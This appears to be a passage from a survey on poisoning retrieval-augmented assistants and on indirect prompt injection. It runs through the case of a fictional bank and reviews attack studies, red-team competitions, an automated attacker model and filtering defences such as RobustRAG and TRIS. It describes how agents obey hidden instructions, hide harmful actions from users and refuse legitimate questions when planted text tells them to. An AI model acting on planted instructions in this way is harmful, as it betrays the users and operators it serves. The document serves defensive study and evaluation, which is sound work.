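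The scoring method also affects the success rates. Zou and colleagues and Zhurekbay and colleagues counted a success whenever the false answer appeared in the reply, even if the model mentioned it only to reject it. Qian had GPT-4 judge whether the reply endorsed the false answer, which lowered the main result from 68.9% to 57.5%. By the same standard, PoisonedRAG with one planted text per question succeeded 48.2% of the time, about half its original rate. The planted claims may not have caused all of Qian's 57.5%, because the judge still counted 21.3% of replies as successes when the planted passage contained no false claim.

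### Where stronger models resisted

Zhurekbay and colleagues provide the best evidence on newer models, because they ran five single-document attacks on the same eight models. They used only questions the system had answered correctly before the attack. Their own attack succeeded 83.5% of the time on four smaller or cheaper models, including GPT-5-mini, and an average of about 53% of the time on GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-flash.

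An older attack, which presents the correct answer as out of date, lost much less of its effect, falling from 76.5% to about 65%. The difference was largest with GPT-5.5:

| How the planted text treats the correct answer | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a misconception | 44% | 44% | 31% |
| As out of date | 76% | 91% | 69% |

Zhurekbay and colleagues suggest that when a document denies a fact, a model can check the denial against what it learned in training, but its training cannot show whether the fact has changed since. They did not test this explanation. If it is right, better training in general knowledge will not solve the problem, because the model would still have little basis for distinguishing a false notice that the hotline number has changed from a genuine notice that a fee has changed.

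The attacks sometimes worked better on newer models. DenialRAG's average success rate rose from 52.3% on GPT-4o to 69.3% on GPT-5.2, then fell to 39.7% on GPT-5.5. InceptionRAG worked better on more capable models, succeeding 88% of the time on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 46% on Llama-2-7B for Natural Questions. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to reasoning ability, since a model that cannot combine the two documents cannot reach the false conclusion. That is plausible, but the two models also differ in many other ways.

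### Whole topics and triggers

All of these attackers know which question they are targeting. Xu and colleagues found the same assumption of a fixed, known target in 33 of the 64 attack papers they reviewed. The other 31 study attacks on questions or records that the attacker cannot list in advance.

Some of those attacks cover a whole topic. GASLITE optimises text to rank highly for unseen questions about a concept, while MIRAGE simulates different kinds of users to predict what they will ask. UniC-RAG groups many questions by similarity and generates a small set of texts to cover them all. Tran and colleagues point out that its success depends on how well the attacker's sample represents the questions people really ask. Topic-FlipRAG is designed to shift the opinion an assistant expresses across a topic. Its results measure changes in stance, so they are not comparable with the rates above.

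Covering more questions makes each text less effective. In Qian's tests, texts written for one question reached the top ten 84.6% of the time, compared with 76.3% for texts written for two related questions and 58.4% for texts written for five.

Planted text can also make an assistant refuse legitimate questions, as in two attacks that Xu and colleagues list, Blocker and MutedRAG. In this way, an attacker could stop Larkfield's assistant from giving out the real hotline number, without having to supply a false one.

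In a triggered attack, the planted text ranks highly only when the question contains a word or phrase the attacker chose. At Larkfield, a post might appear only when a customer names a particular rival bank, and not in response to ordinary questions about mortgages. Staff who checked the assistant with a sample of common questions would probably miss it.

Triggered attacks usually require more access than ordinary poisoning. According to Tran and colleagues, two of the best-known, Phantom and AgentPoison, assume the attacker has full access to both the retriever and the generator. The AIP attack works without that access, but the attacker has to get the trigger phrase into the instructions that accompany the user's question. TrojanRAG puts the trigger into the retriever during training, so Larkfield could not prevent this by screening documents.

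### What the experiments take for granted

Outside a laboratory, an attacker must also get the text into the corpus. The chance that a planted text produces a false answer is roughly

$$P(\text{admitted}) \times P(\text{retrieved} \mid \text{admitted}) \times P(\text{followed} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

The experiments insert the text directly into the index, which sets the first probability to 1. In Qian's main test, the planted text reached the top five for 76.8% of questions and the overall success rate was 57.5%, so the model followed the planted text about three-quarters of the time when it was retrieved. If Larkfield's screening stopped 90% of false posts, any one false post would have about a 6% chance of success.

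There is little evidence about how likely a planted document is to get into a real corpus. Lu and colleagues explicitly leave this question outside their study. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that attackers could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia documents, and mention fake news, malicious websites and company insiders as other routes. Qian showed 50 planted passages to three volunteers with experience of editing Wikipedia, who rated 78% likely to survive an initial review. Nobody submitted the passages to Wikipedia, so this shows only that they looked plausible.

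The attacker also needs to know what people will ask, though not the exact words. When Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 rephrase the target questions, PoisonedRAG still succeeded 79% to 93% of the time. Zhang and colleagues found that rewritten questions retrieved both of their documents at least 99.8% of the time. In Qian's harder test, the false answer had to persist through three rephrasings, and about a third of the original successes failed. Predicting the questions is only a small obstacle when the target is a bank, because anyone can guess that customers will ask about fees and hotlines.

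The effect of competing genuine passages depends on the attack. When Zhang and colleagues planted two PoisonedRAG texts per question and gave the model ten passages, the success rate was between 32% and 76%. Genuine passages weakened DenialRAG much less. On Llama-3.1-8B, it succeeded 86% of the time when the model received only the planted passage and 83% when it also received 19 genuine ones. On Mistral-7B, the rate rose slightly. Zhurekbay and colleagues ran this test only on those two small models, and some of the extra passages may not have contained the correct answer. In a company's corpus, a single page may be the only genuine source for a fact, especially if staff have carefully removed duplicates.

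Well-known answers are harder to change. Qian's attack failed on established constants such as the speed of light, and such cases made up about 18% of its failures. The public test sets mostly ask about facts that a model could have learned in training, but a model is unlikely to have learned Larkfield's hotline number or fees that way. In this respect, the experiments may understate the danger to a company's private facts.

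### Closed and open corpora

A closed corpus offers the best protection against the first step, admission. To plant a document among pages that Larkfield's staff write and approve, an outsider would need an accomplice inside the bank, a stolen account or a supplier whose documents the bank imports. A text that did get in could be very effective, because it would compete with few genuine passages and the bank may have instructed the assistant to answer only from its documents. If the assistant is open to the public, an attacker could also still try out wordings, as Zhang and colleagues' attack requires.

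On the open web, almost anyone can publish a page, so the attacker's main task is to outrank the legitimate ones. That is difficult for a popular question with thousands of good answers and easier for an obscure one. Propaganda networks and others have already tried to manipulate deployed search assistants this way.

A corpus that takes in forum posts, reviews or emails can have both weaknesses. Any customer can write to it, and a false post about Larkfield's hotline may compete with only one or two genuine pages. The bank could still let the assistant search the forum for tips on using the app, but have it answer questions about phone numbers, fees and payments from official pages only.

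### The cost of one lapse

These attacks are also evidence that choosing documents gives an operator control, since adding one passage was often enough to change an answer. Larkfield can use the same mechanism honestly by writing a correct page that closely matches what customers ask.

Screening is harder because an attacker needs to get only one document through. Suppose a filter stops 99% of planted texts and an attacker submits 100. If the filter's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one text enters the corpus is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. Varied wording can make a text harder to catch, and automatic detection methods differ in how well they detect natural-looking passages.

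The damage then depends on how quickly someone removes the text. If 40 customers a day ask for the fraud hotline and half of them receive the false number, 200 people will have received it after ten days. If Larkfield deletes the post after one day, 20 people will have received it.

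## Red-team tests of instructions hidden in retrieved text

The planted documents in those experiments mostly contained false claims. In indirect prompt injection, the planted text is an instruction, like the stranger's emailed request for Larkfield's assistant to forward account statements. Developers and outside testers estimate how often models obey such instructions by red-teaming, or attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

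### Why a model can obey a document

Larkfield's payment software reads the amount of a transfer from one field and the type of transaction from another, so nothing a customer types as the amount can turn a balance query into a payment. A language model, by contrast, receives instructions and documents as one continuous text. Software adds markers to show where each piece begins, but the markers are also text, and they affect the model only because its developer trained it on conversations that contained them. From those examples, the model learned to do what operators and users ask and to treat documents as material to work on. Because this behavior is learned, it may not hold for an email unlike those examples.

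Kai Greshake and colleagues described this weakness in 2023 in *Not What You've Signed Up For*. According to *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the 2023 paper characterised the threat as indirect prompt injection and demonstrated data theft and other attacks on deployed systems.

A model that ignored every instruction in a document would be safe from these attacks but much less useful. Suppose a customer uploads a mortgage form and asks Larkfield's assistant to complete it. The form tells applicants who rent to skip section B. If the customer rents, the assistant should follow that instruction, because the customer asked for help with the form. But the file also contains a question in white type on a white background. The customer can't see it, but the assistant reads the file's text and answers it. The question may be left over from an old version of the form, or a fraudster may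 have added it to collect personal details, and its wording alone doesn't show which.

Operators create the same difficulty when they store procedures in the corpus, as in Shi and colleagues' imaginary bank, because the model must then follow some retrieved instructions and not others.

### A competition to fool 13 models

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with several AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes. Participants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios. In 18 scenarios the agent used tools for jobs such as shopping or finance, in 15 it worked on code, and in eight it operated a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard.

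In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker controls part of a marketing email in the inbox. The attack succeeds if the assistant marks a message about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of the summary. Most scenarios likewise required the agent to take a harmful action and give the user no sign of it in its final reply. A program usually checked the action, and a model judged the reply.

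The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models now have successors, including those announced in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

These rates may differ from what would happen at a bank. Participants could see the whole conversation before they wrote their text, and they knew exactly which action to cause. A stranger emailing a Larkfield customer would know much less. On the other hand, the rates leave out attacks that worked but came to light, even though a stranger who received a customer's statements from Larkfield's assistant would still have them after the assistant admitted sending them. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply also met the judge's criteria in roughly half of those.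 Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 took the harmful action in between 1% and 3% of attempts.

### The same attacks on different models

The participants chose which models to attack and how, so the competition wasn't a controlled comparison. Dziemian and colleagues therefore selected 2,679 attacks that had each succeeded against at least one model and ran them again on all 13 models and two others. The Kimi models in the table cannot process images and received 2,449 of the attacks.

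| Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16% |
| Kimi K2, reasoning before it answers | 30% |
| Kimi K2, answering directly | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% |
| Nova 1 Premier | 51% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 53% |

The highest attack success rate is about 20 times the lowest, even though every model faced essentially the same hostile text. The selection of attacks exaggerates the gap somewhat, because more attacks had succeeded against the weak models, so more of the sample was written specifically for them. But the difference remains when the attacks were developed against other models. Attacks that had succeeded against GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 worked more than 10% of the time on every other model in the competition except Claude Opus 4.5, where they worked 1% to 5% of the time.

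General ability explains little of the difference between models in how often attacks succeeded. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on a hard science test, but attempts in the competition succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Across all the models, the correlation between science scores and success rates was weak and could have been due to chance. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training recipe matter more than its general ability.

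The wording of an attack also matters. The 44 attacks in the sample that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. None of the sampled attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL succeeded on Claude Opus 4.5. An attacker who doesn't know which model Larkfield rents could therefore develop an attack against the most resistant model and expect it to work on many others. One template, which presented the conversation as a simulation with a control panel, worked with minor changes in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

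### Agents that work through a whole task

In the competition, the hostile text appeared near the end of a prepared conversation, and each agent had one turn to respond. Nguyen and colleagues instead ran agents through whole tasks. They wrote 40 tasks, such as fixing software or organising files, and 56 attacks, such as stealing login keys or creating an administrator account. They hid the instructions in file names, file contents, settings, archives and program output. The agents worked in isolated virtual computers, typing one command at a time.

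The tests covered 19 models in 26,220 attacked runs without any added defence. Averaged over the models, attacks succeeded in 19.6% of runs according to a judging model, and in 15.4% according to automatic checks for evidence such as stolen files. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate from the judge, 3.2%, but a spending limit cut many of its runs short, so this doesn't show that it was the most resistant. Its rate on the automatic checks was 11.4%. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-Nano had the next lowest rate from the judge, at 8.4%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview had the highest, at 41.9%.

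GPT-5 followed the hidden instructions in 26.3% of runs and completed the user's task in 94.3%. Nguyen and colleagues found that it often treated the planted text as a legitimate step in the job. This confusion, which the mortgage form could also cause, makes the attack hard to notice because the user still gets the work they asked for. No model openly refused in more than 1% of runs.

The software around a model also affected the results. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 cases in which an attack had worked and repeated them with the same models inside two commercial coding tools, Claude Code and Codex CLI. Only 22.4% worked again. Part of that drop is probably chance, because an attack that works once can fail when repeated under identical conditions, as Dziemian and colleagues found when they reran attacks on the models they had originally worked on. Even so, a published attack success rate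 may not hold for a product that runs the same model in different software.

### The same words as a message or as a document

Retrieval itself may make a hostile text more effective. In *TRACER*, Mishra, Lahlou and Lukas (2026) kept the text of each attack fixed and changed only how it reached the model. After a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, had answered a school mathematics problem, they showed it the hostile text as a follow-up message, a retrieved document, a tool output or a message from another agent, and asked for a new answer. An attack succeeded if a correct answer became a wrong one.

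The first test covered six snapshots of a model being trained to resist hostile follow-up messages. These messages succeeded in 173 of 960 cases, or 18%. When the same text arrived as a retrieved document, it succeeded in 509 of 960, or 53%. The training had apparently taught the model to resist one kind of message rather than the hostile content itself.

This is good evidence that resistance in conversation need not carry over to retrieval, but it doesn't show why. Presenting the text as a document also changed its formatting, its position and the labels around it, and Mishra and colleagues did not separate these effects. Two of their three kinds of attack offered false reasoning or a supposedly verified answer, so they are closer to corpus poisoning than to injection. The third kind gave explicit instructions, which worked on the original model 70% of the time as a follow-up message and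 92% to 96% of the time in the other three forms.

Training on hostile documents cut the success rate of attacks in documents from 65.5% for the original model to 6.1%, while accuracy on problems without an attack stayed around 80%. But attacks on the retrained model still worked about 26% of the time when they arrived as tool output or as messages from other agents. When Mishra and colleagues trained on both documents and tool output, the average success rate across all four forms of attack was 13.9%. Attacks written with knowledge of the defence raised the rate for documents from 6.1% to 23.8%.

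Attacks would rarely succeed against a model that ignored documents, but such a model would be useless to Larkfield. Mishra and colleagues therefore rewarded the model for correcting an answer when a document contained valid evidence and penalised it for abandoning a correct answer because of invalid evidence. When the document contained useful information, the retrained model answered 83% of the problems correctly. They tested this training only on small models, so frontier models may behave differently. Even so, an operator comparing suppliers should ask whether their injection tests used retrieved documents or only messages in a conversation.

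### Training a model against an automated attacker

Human red-teamers are expensive and cannot write enough attacks to train a large model. *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI built to automate this work. Each training scenario specifies what GPT-Red controls, such as the body of an email or part of a web page, and what counts as a successful attack. GPT-Red writes an attack, observes a defending model's response and tries again. It earns a reward when an attack succeeds. The defending models earn a reward for resisting the attack and completing their original task, so refusing to work earns them nothing. As the defending models improve, GPT-Red has to find new attacks.

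OpenAI then used GPT-Red to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6. It released GPT-5.6 to the public but kept GPT-Red internal. By the end of its training, GPT-Red could successfully attack nearly every model it faced, up to and including GPT-5.5.

To test GPT-Red on unfamiliar scenarios, OpenAI built a copy of the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe and used GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of the scenarios, while human participants did so in 13%. The model and the scenarios were the same, so the gap comes from the attackers. Some of the gap may come from the number of attempts, since software can keep trying for longer than a person. A low success rate can therefore mean either that a model is resistant or that its attackers were not very good.

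GPT-Red also successfully attacked a real system, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it achieved all three of its aims against the live agent. It cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, had the agent order a product worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order. These actions are closer to what a bank would worry about than a wrong answer to a mathematics problem.

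OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of GPT-5.6, failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. Larkfield can't use this figure to estimate the chance that a hidden instruction in an email will succeed, because direct injections are a different category from instructions planted in retrieved content. GPT-5.6 had also trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so it may resist them better than an unfamiliar attacker's. For indirect injection, OpenAI reports that its latest model scored above 97% on several tests involving developer tools and web browsing. OpenAI also found no loss of general ability and no increase in refusals of legitimate requests, which is evidence that the model did not become safer merely by doing less.

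### What a fixed test leaves out

The easiest way to compare models is to test them all on the same attack. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) did this in November for the developer's own model, Beam, and ten other models whose weights anyone can download. Each test paired an ordinary task with a message planted in a tool's output, such as the body of an email. The message was disguised as a request from the user to do another task first, one that served the attacker. The table covers six of the models, each tested in 949 episodes that included an attack.

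| Model | Attacks that succeeded | With a warning in the instructions | Tasks completed when there was no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.0% | 0.0% | 91.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 0.6% | 0.0% | 92.8% |
| Beam | 3.1% | 0.3% | 87.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 17.9% | 0.5% | 85.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.5% | 5.2% | 75.3% |
| Inkling 1T | 43.4% | 1.1% | 83.5% |

The warning told the agent to treat tool output and retrieved content as data and to take its aims only from the user. It made a large difference, yet changed the share of ordinary tasks these six models completed by about two percentage points at most. Nguyen and colleagues got a similar result with five models on tasks where agents were especially vulnerable. Explicit warnings cut the attacks' average success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%, although one model, Gemma-3-12B, then completed noticeably fewer tasks. Larkfield could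 add such a warning without changing any documents, but would need to check that the assistant still followed the bank's procedures when it retrieved them.

By the rule of three used earlier, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3% after no successes in 949 episodes. That limit applies only to this one message in these tasks. Reflection says the test doesn't measure resistance to attackers who adapt their text to the model or the warning.

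Reflection also had Gray Swan test Beam with an automated attacker called Shade, which could make up to 200 attempts in each scenario and learn from its failures. The injection test used 85 records of agents doing real coding and personal tasks, with the hostile text in places an outsider could plausibly reach. Individual attempts rarely succeeded, but Shade found a working attack in most scenarios. Gray Swan had trained Shade against Claude models, so an attacker trained against Beam might do better.

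Fixed tests also become less informative over time, because developers can train on published attacks, and a model may then recognise the familiar wording without becoming much harder to fool. Dziemian and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks adapted to the particular defence under test got past defences with a previously reported attack success rate of zero. Their own competition was adaptive, since participants could see what failed and try again, but it allowed the agent only one turn per attack, so it did not test attackers who gain an agent's cooperation gradually over several messages.

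### One attempt and fifteen attempts

A fraudster can send a Larkfield customer fifteen emails instead of one, and the chance that at least one attack succeeds grows with each email, as it did for repeated attempts to get past a filter. Suppose Larkfield's supplier reports that attacks on its model succeed 0.2% of the time on the first attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in fifteen is $1-0.998^{15}$, or about 3.0%. Suppose also that the supplier's own tests found a success within fifteen attempts only 2.0% of the time. Rounding cannot explain the difference, because even a rate of 0.15%, the lowest that rounds to 0.2%, would give 2.2%.

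This is probably because some scenarios are much weaker than others. If attacks never succeed in 97 of 100 scenarios and succeed on 7% of attempts in the other three, the average success rate for one attempt is 0.21%, and the average chance of at least one success in fifteen attempts is 2.0%. Repeated attempts add less than they would if they were independent, because most of them go into scenarios where attacks never succeed. Similar attempts would have the same effect, since an attacker learns little from later variations of a bad idea. An attacker who learns from each failure would make repeated attempts add more.

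The competition shows a similar pattern with real data. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 in 37 scenarios, an average of about 324 per scenario, and 0.5% succeeded. If every attempt had had the same independent chance of success, about 30 of the scenarios would have had at least one success, but only 13 did. Participants did not divide their attempts evenly, and they reused attacks that had worked, so this is only rough evidence that the model's weaknesses were concentrated in some scenarios.

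Larkfield can manage a weakness more easily if it is concentrated in one kind of task. If most of the failures involve forwarding attachments, the bank can require a person to approve every forwarded attachment. An average over all scenarios would not show where the failures are concentrated, so the bank needs results for each kind of task. It also needs results for repeated attempts, which developers do not always provide. VentureBeat compared three developers' disclosures and found that only one had published attack success rates for 1 to 200 attempts.

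Beam's result suggests a more widespread weakness. If attempts are independent, a success rate of 0.35% per attempt is enough to break half of all scenarios within 200 attempts. A low rate per attempt offers little protection against an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed. Larkfield could limit how many emails from one unknown sender the assistant reads in a day, but a determined attacker would use several addresses.

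### Differences that the corpus cannot explain

All of these tests gave the model the hostile text directly. The formula in the previous section multiplied the chances that a planted text is admitted, retrieved and followed. These tests set the first two chances to 1 and estimate the third. None of them varied how an operator chooses documents, so they can't show whether good curation keeps hostile text out.

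These tests show how much depends on the model once hostile text gets through. In the rerun of the competition's attacks, the success rate was 2.5% for one model and 53% for another. Reflection's single message succeeded between 0% and 43.4% of the time, depending on the model, and adding one instruction cut the 43.4% rate to 1.1%. Each comparison used the same hostile text, so the corpus cannot explain these differences, which come from the models' training and from safeguards such as the operator's instructions.

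An operator can combine this protection with curation. Suppose Larkfield's screening stops 90% of hostile documents and the assistant reads all of the rest. At the rates from the rerun, an attack would then succeed about 5.3% of the time with the weakest model and 0.25% of the time with the strongest. Without screening, the strongest model's rate would be 2.5%, still lower than the weakest model's rate with screening. Combining the two protections could help less than these figures imply, because an attacker skilled enough to get a document past the screening may also be better at writing instructions that the model obeys.

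## Tests of document filtering as a defence

The calculations for Larkfield so far are based on the assumption that its screening stops 90% of hostile documents. Some filters have stopped a larger share in published tests, but mostly against attackers who did not know about them, and they often reduced accuracy in ordinary use.

Larkfield could screen each document once, before indexing it. That leaves time for slow checks, but the filter can't use the customer's question. A filter that runs after the search can use the question and has only a few passages to check, but it has to run while the customer waits. Tran and colleagues sort the defences that act after indexing by whether they change the search, re-rank its results, change how the model answers or trace a bad answer back to its source.

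### Checking one document at a time

Some entry checks are simple rules. For example, Larkfield might reject files with hidden text, or hold back any forum post that contains a phone number and comes from a new account.

Another check looks for unnatural text, because early attacks added strings of gibberish that happened to score well with the retriever. It uses a language model to calculate a document's perplexity:

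$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(w_i \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{i-1})\right)$$

Here $p$ is the probability the model assigns to each of the $n$ tokens, given the tokens before it. A perplexity of 143 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 143 equally likely tokens.

In *RAGPart & RAGMask*, Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025) measured the perplexity of documents from Natural Questions. Unaltered documents scored 143, and gibberish optimised against one retriever raised the score to 989. But adding the target question to a document lowered the score to 119, and having a language model paraphrase the document to match the question lowered it to 74. A filter that rejects documents with high perplexity would pass the last two kinds of altered document more readily than the genuine ones.

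Classifiers that look for instructions are small models that developers train on examples of attacks and harmless text. They can't catch a false hotline number, since a post that just states the number contains no instruction. They also raise false alarms. A bank letter that begins "Please ignore our previous letter" could easily trigger one. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, ran five of these classifiers on 113 harmless prompts containing words that are common in attacks. ProtectAIv2 flagged 53.9% of the prompts, and 23.8% once the researchers removed those words. LakeraGuard's rate fell only from 58.5% to 47.7%, so most of its false alarms had other causes. PromptGuard2 did much better, flagging 11.5% with the words and 1.7% without.

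Models that developers retrain to resist injection can learn similar shortcuts. Li and colleagues put two harmless exam questions in one prompt. An ordinary Llama 3 model refused the second question 4% of the time. A version retrained with a defence called StruQ refused it 90% of the time, but refused the first only 6% of the time. Attacks in the training data often came late in the prompt, and the model had apparently learned to reject whatever came last. The models are small and old, but the experiment shows why a defence shouldn't be judged only by the share of attacks it blocks.

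### Splitting and masking documents

Pathmanathan and colleagues propose two defences, RAGPart and RAGMask, that change how the retriever scores documents. They target an attacker who adds text to a document that has little to do with the question so that the retriever returns it.

RAGPart splits each document into, say, five fragments and encodes each fragment as a list of numbers. It then averages the lists in every possible group of three, which gives ten versions of the document. It runs ten searches, using a different version of each document each time, and returns the documents that appear most often in the results. If the attacker's added text sits in one fragment, the two other fragments in a group dilute it.

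Pathmanathan and colleagues assume that a group misleads the retriever only if at least two of its three fragments contain the attacker's text. If two of the five fragments contain it, three of the ten possible groups meet that condition, and the other seven outvote them. If three fragments contain it, seven groups meet the condition, and the argument no longer shows that the search is protected. In their tests, spreading gibberish throughout a document still did not defeat RAGPart, but they had not optimised the gibberish against it.

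RAGMask hides a few tokens at a time and recalculates the document's similarity to the question. It keeps the hidden tokens $m$ in document $d$ only if

$$\sigma(q, d \setminus m) + \delta > \sigma(q, d)$$

where $\sigma$ is the similarity score and $\delta$ is the largest drop the operator will accept. If hiding a few words lowers the score by more than that, RAGMask deletes them and ranks the document again.

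The table gives results for FiQA, a set of financial questions, under the paraphrasing attack. An attack succeeds here if the search returns at least one planted document, whether or not that document would have changed a model's answer. The last three columns show how often the search returned at least one correct document without an attack.

| Retriever | Attack success, no defence | RAGPart | RAGMask | Correct document found, no defence | RAGPart | RAGMask |
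|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 94% | 11% | 7% | 58% | 36% | 41% |
| ANCE | 86% | 4% | 5% | 33% | 17% | 20% |
| Multilingual E5 | 95% | 14% | 7% | 79% | 60% | 67% |
| GTE Large | 83% | 6% | 5% | 64% | 43% | 47% |

On Natural Questions, RAGPart cut ANCE's rate of finding a correct document from 55% to 18%, so the table doesn't support Pathmanathan and colleagues' description of the loss of ordinary performance as minimal. RAGMask's two sets of figures also come from different settings. A separate test on FiQA shows the trade-off more fairly. With the strictest $\delta$, attack success fell from 95% to 7%, and the search found a correct document 66% of the time, down from 74%. With a $\delta$ ten times as large, the search found a correct document as often as it did without the defence, but 49% of attacks succeeded.

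Neither defence is designed to stop a document that is false but on topic, such as the hotline post. Pathmanathan and colleagues give the example of a page that says Mount Everest is in Spain. The page is relevant to a question about where Everest is, and a retriever cannot detect that it is wrong.

### Comparing passages with each other

Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, put three filters between the search and the model. The first uses a second encoder to sort the 50 retrieved passages into three clusters and keeps the largest. The second discards passages whose opening words overlap too much with the question. The optional third filter has a model answer from memory, then drops any passage that strongly contradicts that answer unless there is evidence that the facts have changed.

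They attacked 100 questions from each of three test sets with five PoisonedRAG texts per question. The results below use the first two filters.

| | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, TRIS | Accuracy with no attack or defence | Accuracy under attack, TRIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 67% | 3% | 76% | 74% |
| HotpotQA | 87% | 14% | 74% | 58% |
| MS-MARCO | 64% | 4% | 82% | 76% |

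Most of the improvement comes from the overlap check, which on its own cut attack success on Natural Questions from 67% to 4%. PoisonedRAG texts begin by repeating the question, so the check catches them easily. When Munir and colleagues reworded the repeated question, nearly all the planted texts still reached the top 50 and the overlap check removed almost none of them. The reworded attacks succeeded 45% of the time with no defence, 32% with two filters and 15% with all three. The third filter added 16 to 19 seconds per question.

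That rewording represents the mildest of three kinds of informed attacker that Munir and colleagues describe. They did not test the other two, one who knows which second encoder the defence uses and one who knows all its settings.

Larkfield's assistant reads three passages per question, far fewer than this design's clustering needs. When Munir and colleagues retrieved only five, attacks succeeded at least 85% of the time. The third filter also depends on what the model learned in training. On ten questions about events after the model's training, the filter made no judgement and kept every passage, which avoids discarding correct passages but provides no protection. If the model instead relies on a typical fee it learned from other banks, the filter might discard Larkfield's correct fee table.

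### Answering from each passage separately

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, a defence with a mathematical guarantee. RobustRAG has the model answer separately from each passage, or each small group of passages, and then combines the answers. A planted passage, however persuasive, can therefore corrupt only the one answer that draws on it.

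The simplest way to combine short answers is a vote. Suppose the software retrieves $k$ passages and the attacker controls $m$ of them. The planted passages push the $m$ lowest-ranked honest ones out of the results, so $k - m$ honest passages remain. If the leading answer has $v_1$ votes among these and the next has $v_2$, no planted text can change the result when

$$v_1 - v_2 > m$$

because the attacker can add at most $m$ votes to the runner-up.

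Suppose a customer asks for Larkfield's fraud hotline and the software retrieves five passages. A page on lost cards might lead the model to give the lost-card number instead, and some pages contain no number.

| Planted passages | Honest votes for the hotline | Honest votes for the lost-card number | Lead | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | Guaranteed |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | The attacker can force a tie |
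| 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | Guaranteed |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | The attacker wins 3 to 2 |

The guarantee therefore needs several genuine passages that each contain the full answer. If Larkfield's staff have removed duplicates and only the contact page gives the hotline, the correct number gets one vote, and a single planted post can tie it. Voting also fails on questions that require the model to combine facts from two passages, such as the transfer fee and the exchange-rate margin. It doesn't help if the genuine pages share the same mistake.

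Longer answers rarely match word for word, so Xiang and colleagues count keywords or combine the model's word-by-word probabilities instead. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about the news, their system, RobustRAG, answered 71% correctly with no attack, compared with 69% for ordinary RAG. For 38% of questions, they could prove that the answer would be right whatever the attacker wrote. Against actual attacks, RobustRAG did much better than its proven minimum, cutting attack success rates from over 90% to about 10%. Most of their tests allow one planted passage among ten, and *PRA-RAG* (2026), a newer method with a similar aim, by default tests one among eight.

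Other researchers have found larger losses of accuracy. Munir and colleagues tested their own simplified version of RobustRAG on HotpotQA and measured accuracies from 5% to 67%, depending partly on its settings.

### Searching again for evidence

*ShieldRAG* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also has the model answer from each passage separately, but uses the answers to guide a second search. It first drops passages that share unusually few or many words with the question. It then gets a candidate answer from each remaining passage and searches for evidence on each candidate, excluding the passages that produced the candidates. The model extracts the well-supported claims from the new results and combines them with what it learned in training.

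The test mixed planted texts from three attacks. It used Llama-3.1-8B as the model and five retrieved passages, and the ranges cover three test sets.

| | No defence | RobustRAG | ShieldRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, one planted text per question | 20–33% | 15–22% | 3–9% |
| Attack success, five planted texts per question | 64–88% | 56–84% | 5–14% |
| Accuracy with no attack | 55–89% | 43–76% | 63–90% |

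RobustRAG failed with five planted texts, as its mathematics predicts, because few unplanted passages were left in the vote. ShieldRAG did not reduce accuracy here, but with two other retrievers it sometimes did, lowering one model's score on Natural Questions from 79% to 70%. It made nine model calls per question and took nearly five times as long as ordinary RAG.

The model's memory probably accounts for much of ShieldRAG's success. GPT-4o answered 90% of the Natural Questions set with no documents, and 92% to 93% under attack with ShieldRAG. In one of Wei and colleagues' examples, the model correctly gave the number of seasons of a television series from its training, because none of the evidence included it. A model has no such memory of Larkfield's hotline, so ShieldRAG will probably protect the bank less than these figures suggest.

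Wei and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew the first filter's limits. The attacker used GPT-4o to rewrite planted texts until they passed the filter, with up to ten attempts per question. On average, 2.27 of five planted texts survived the filter, up from 1.07, and attack success rose from 20% to 27%. They did not test an attacker who could see the final answers and adjust the texts in response, which anyone with access to a public assistant could try.

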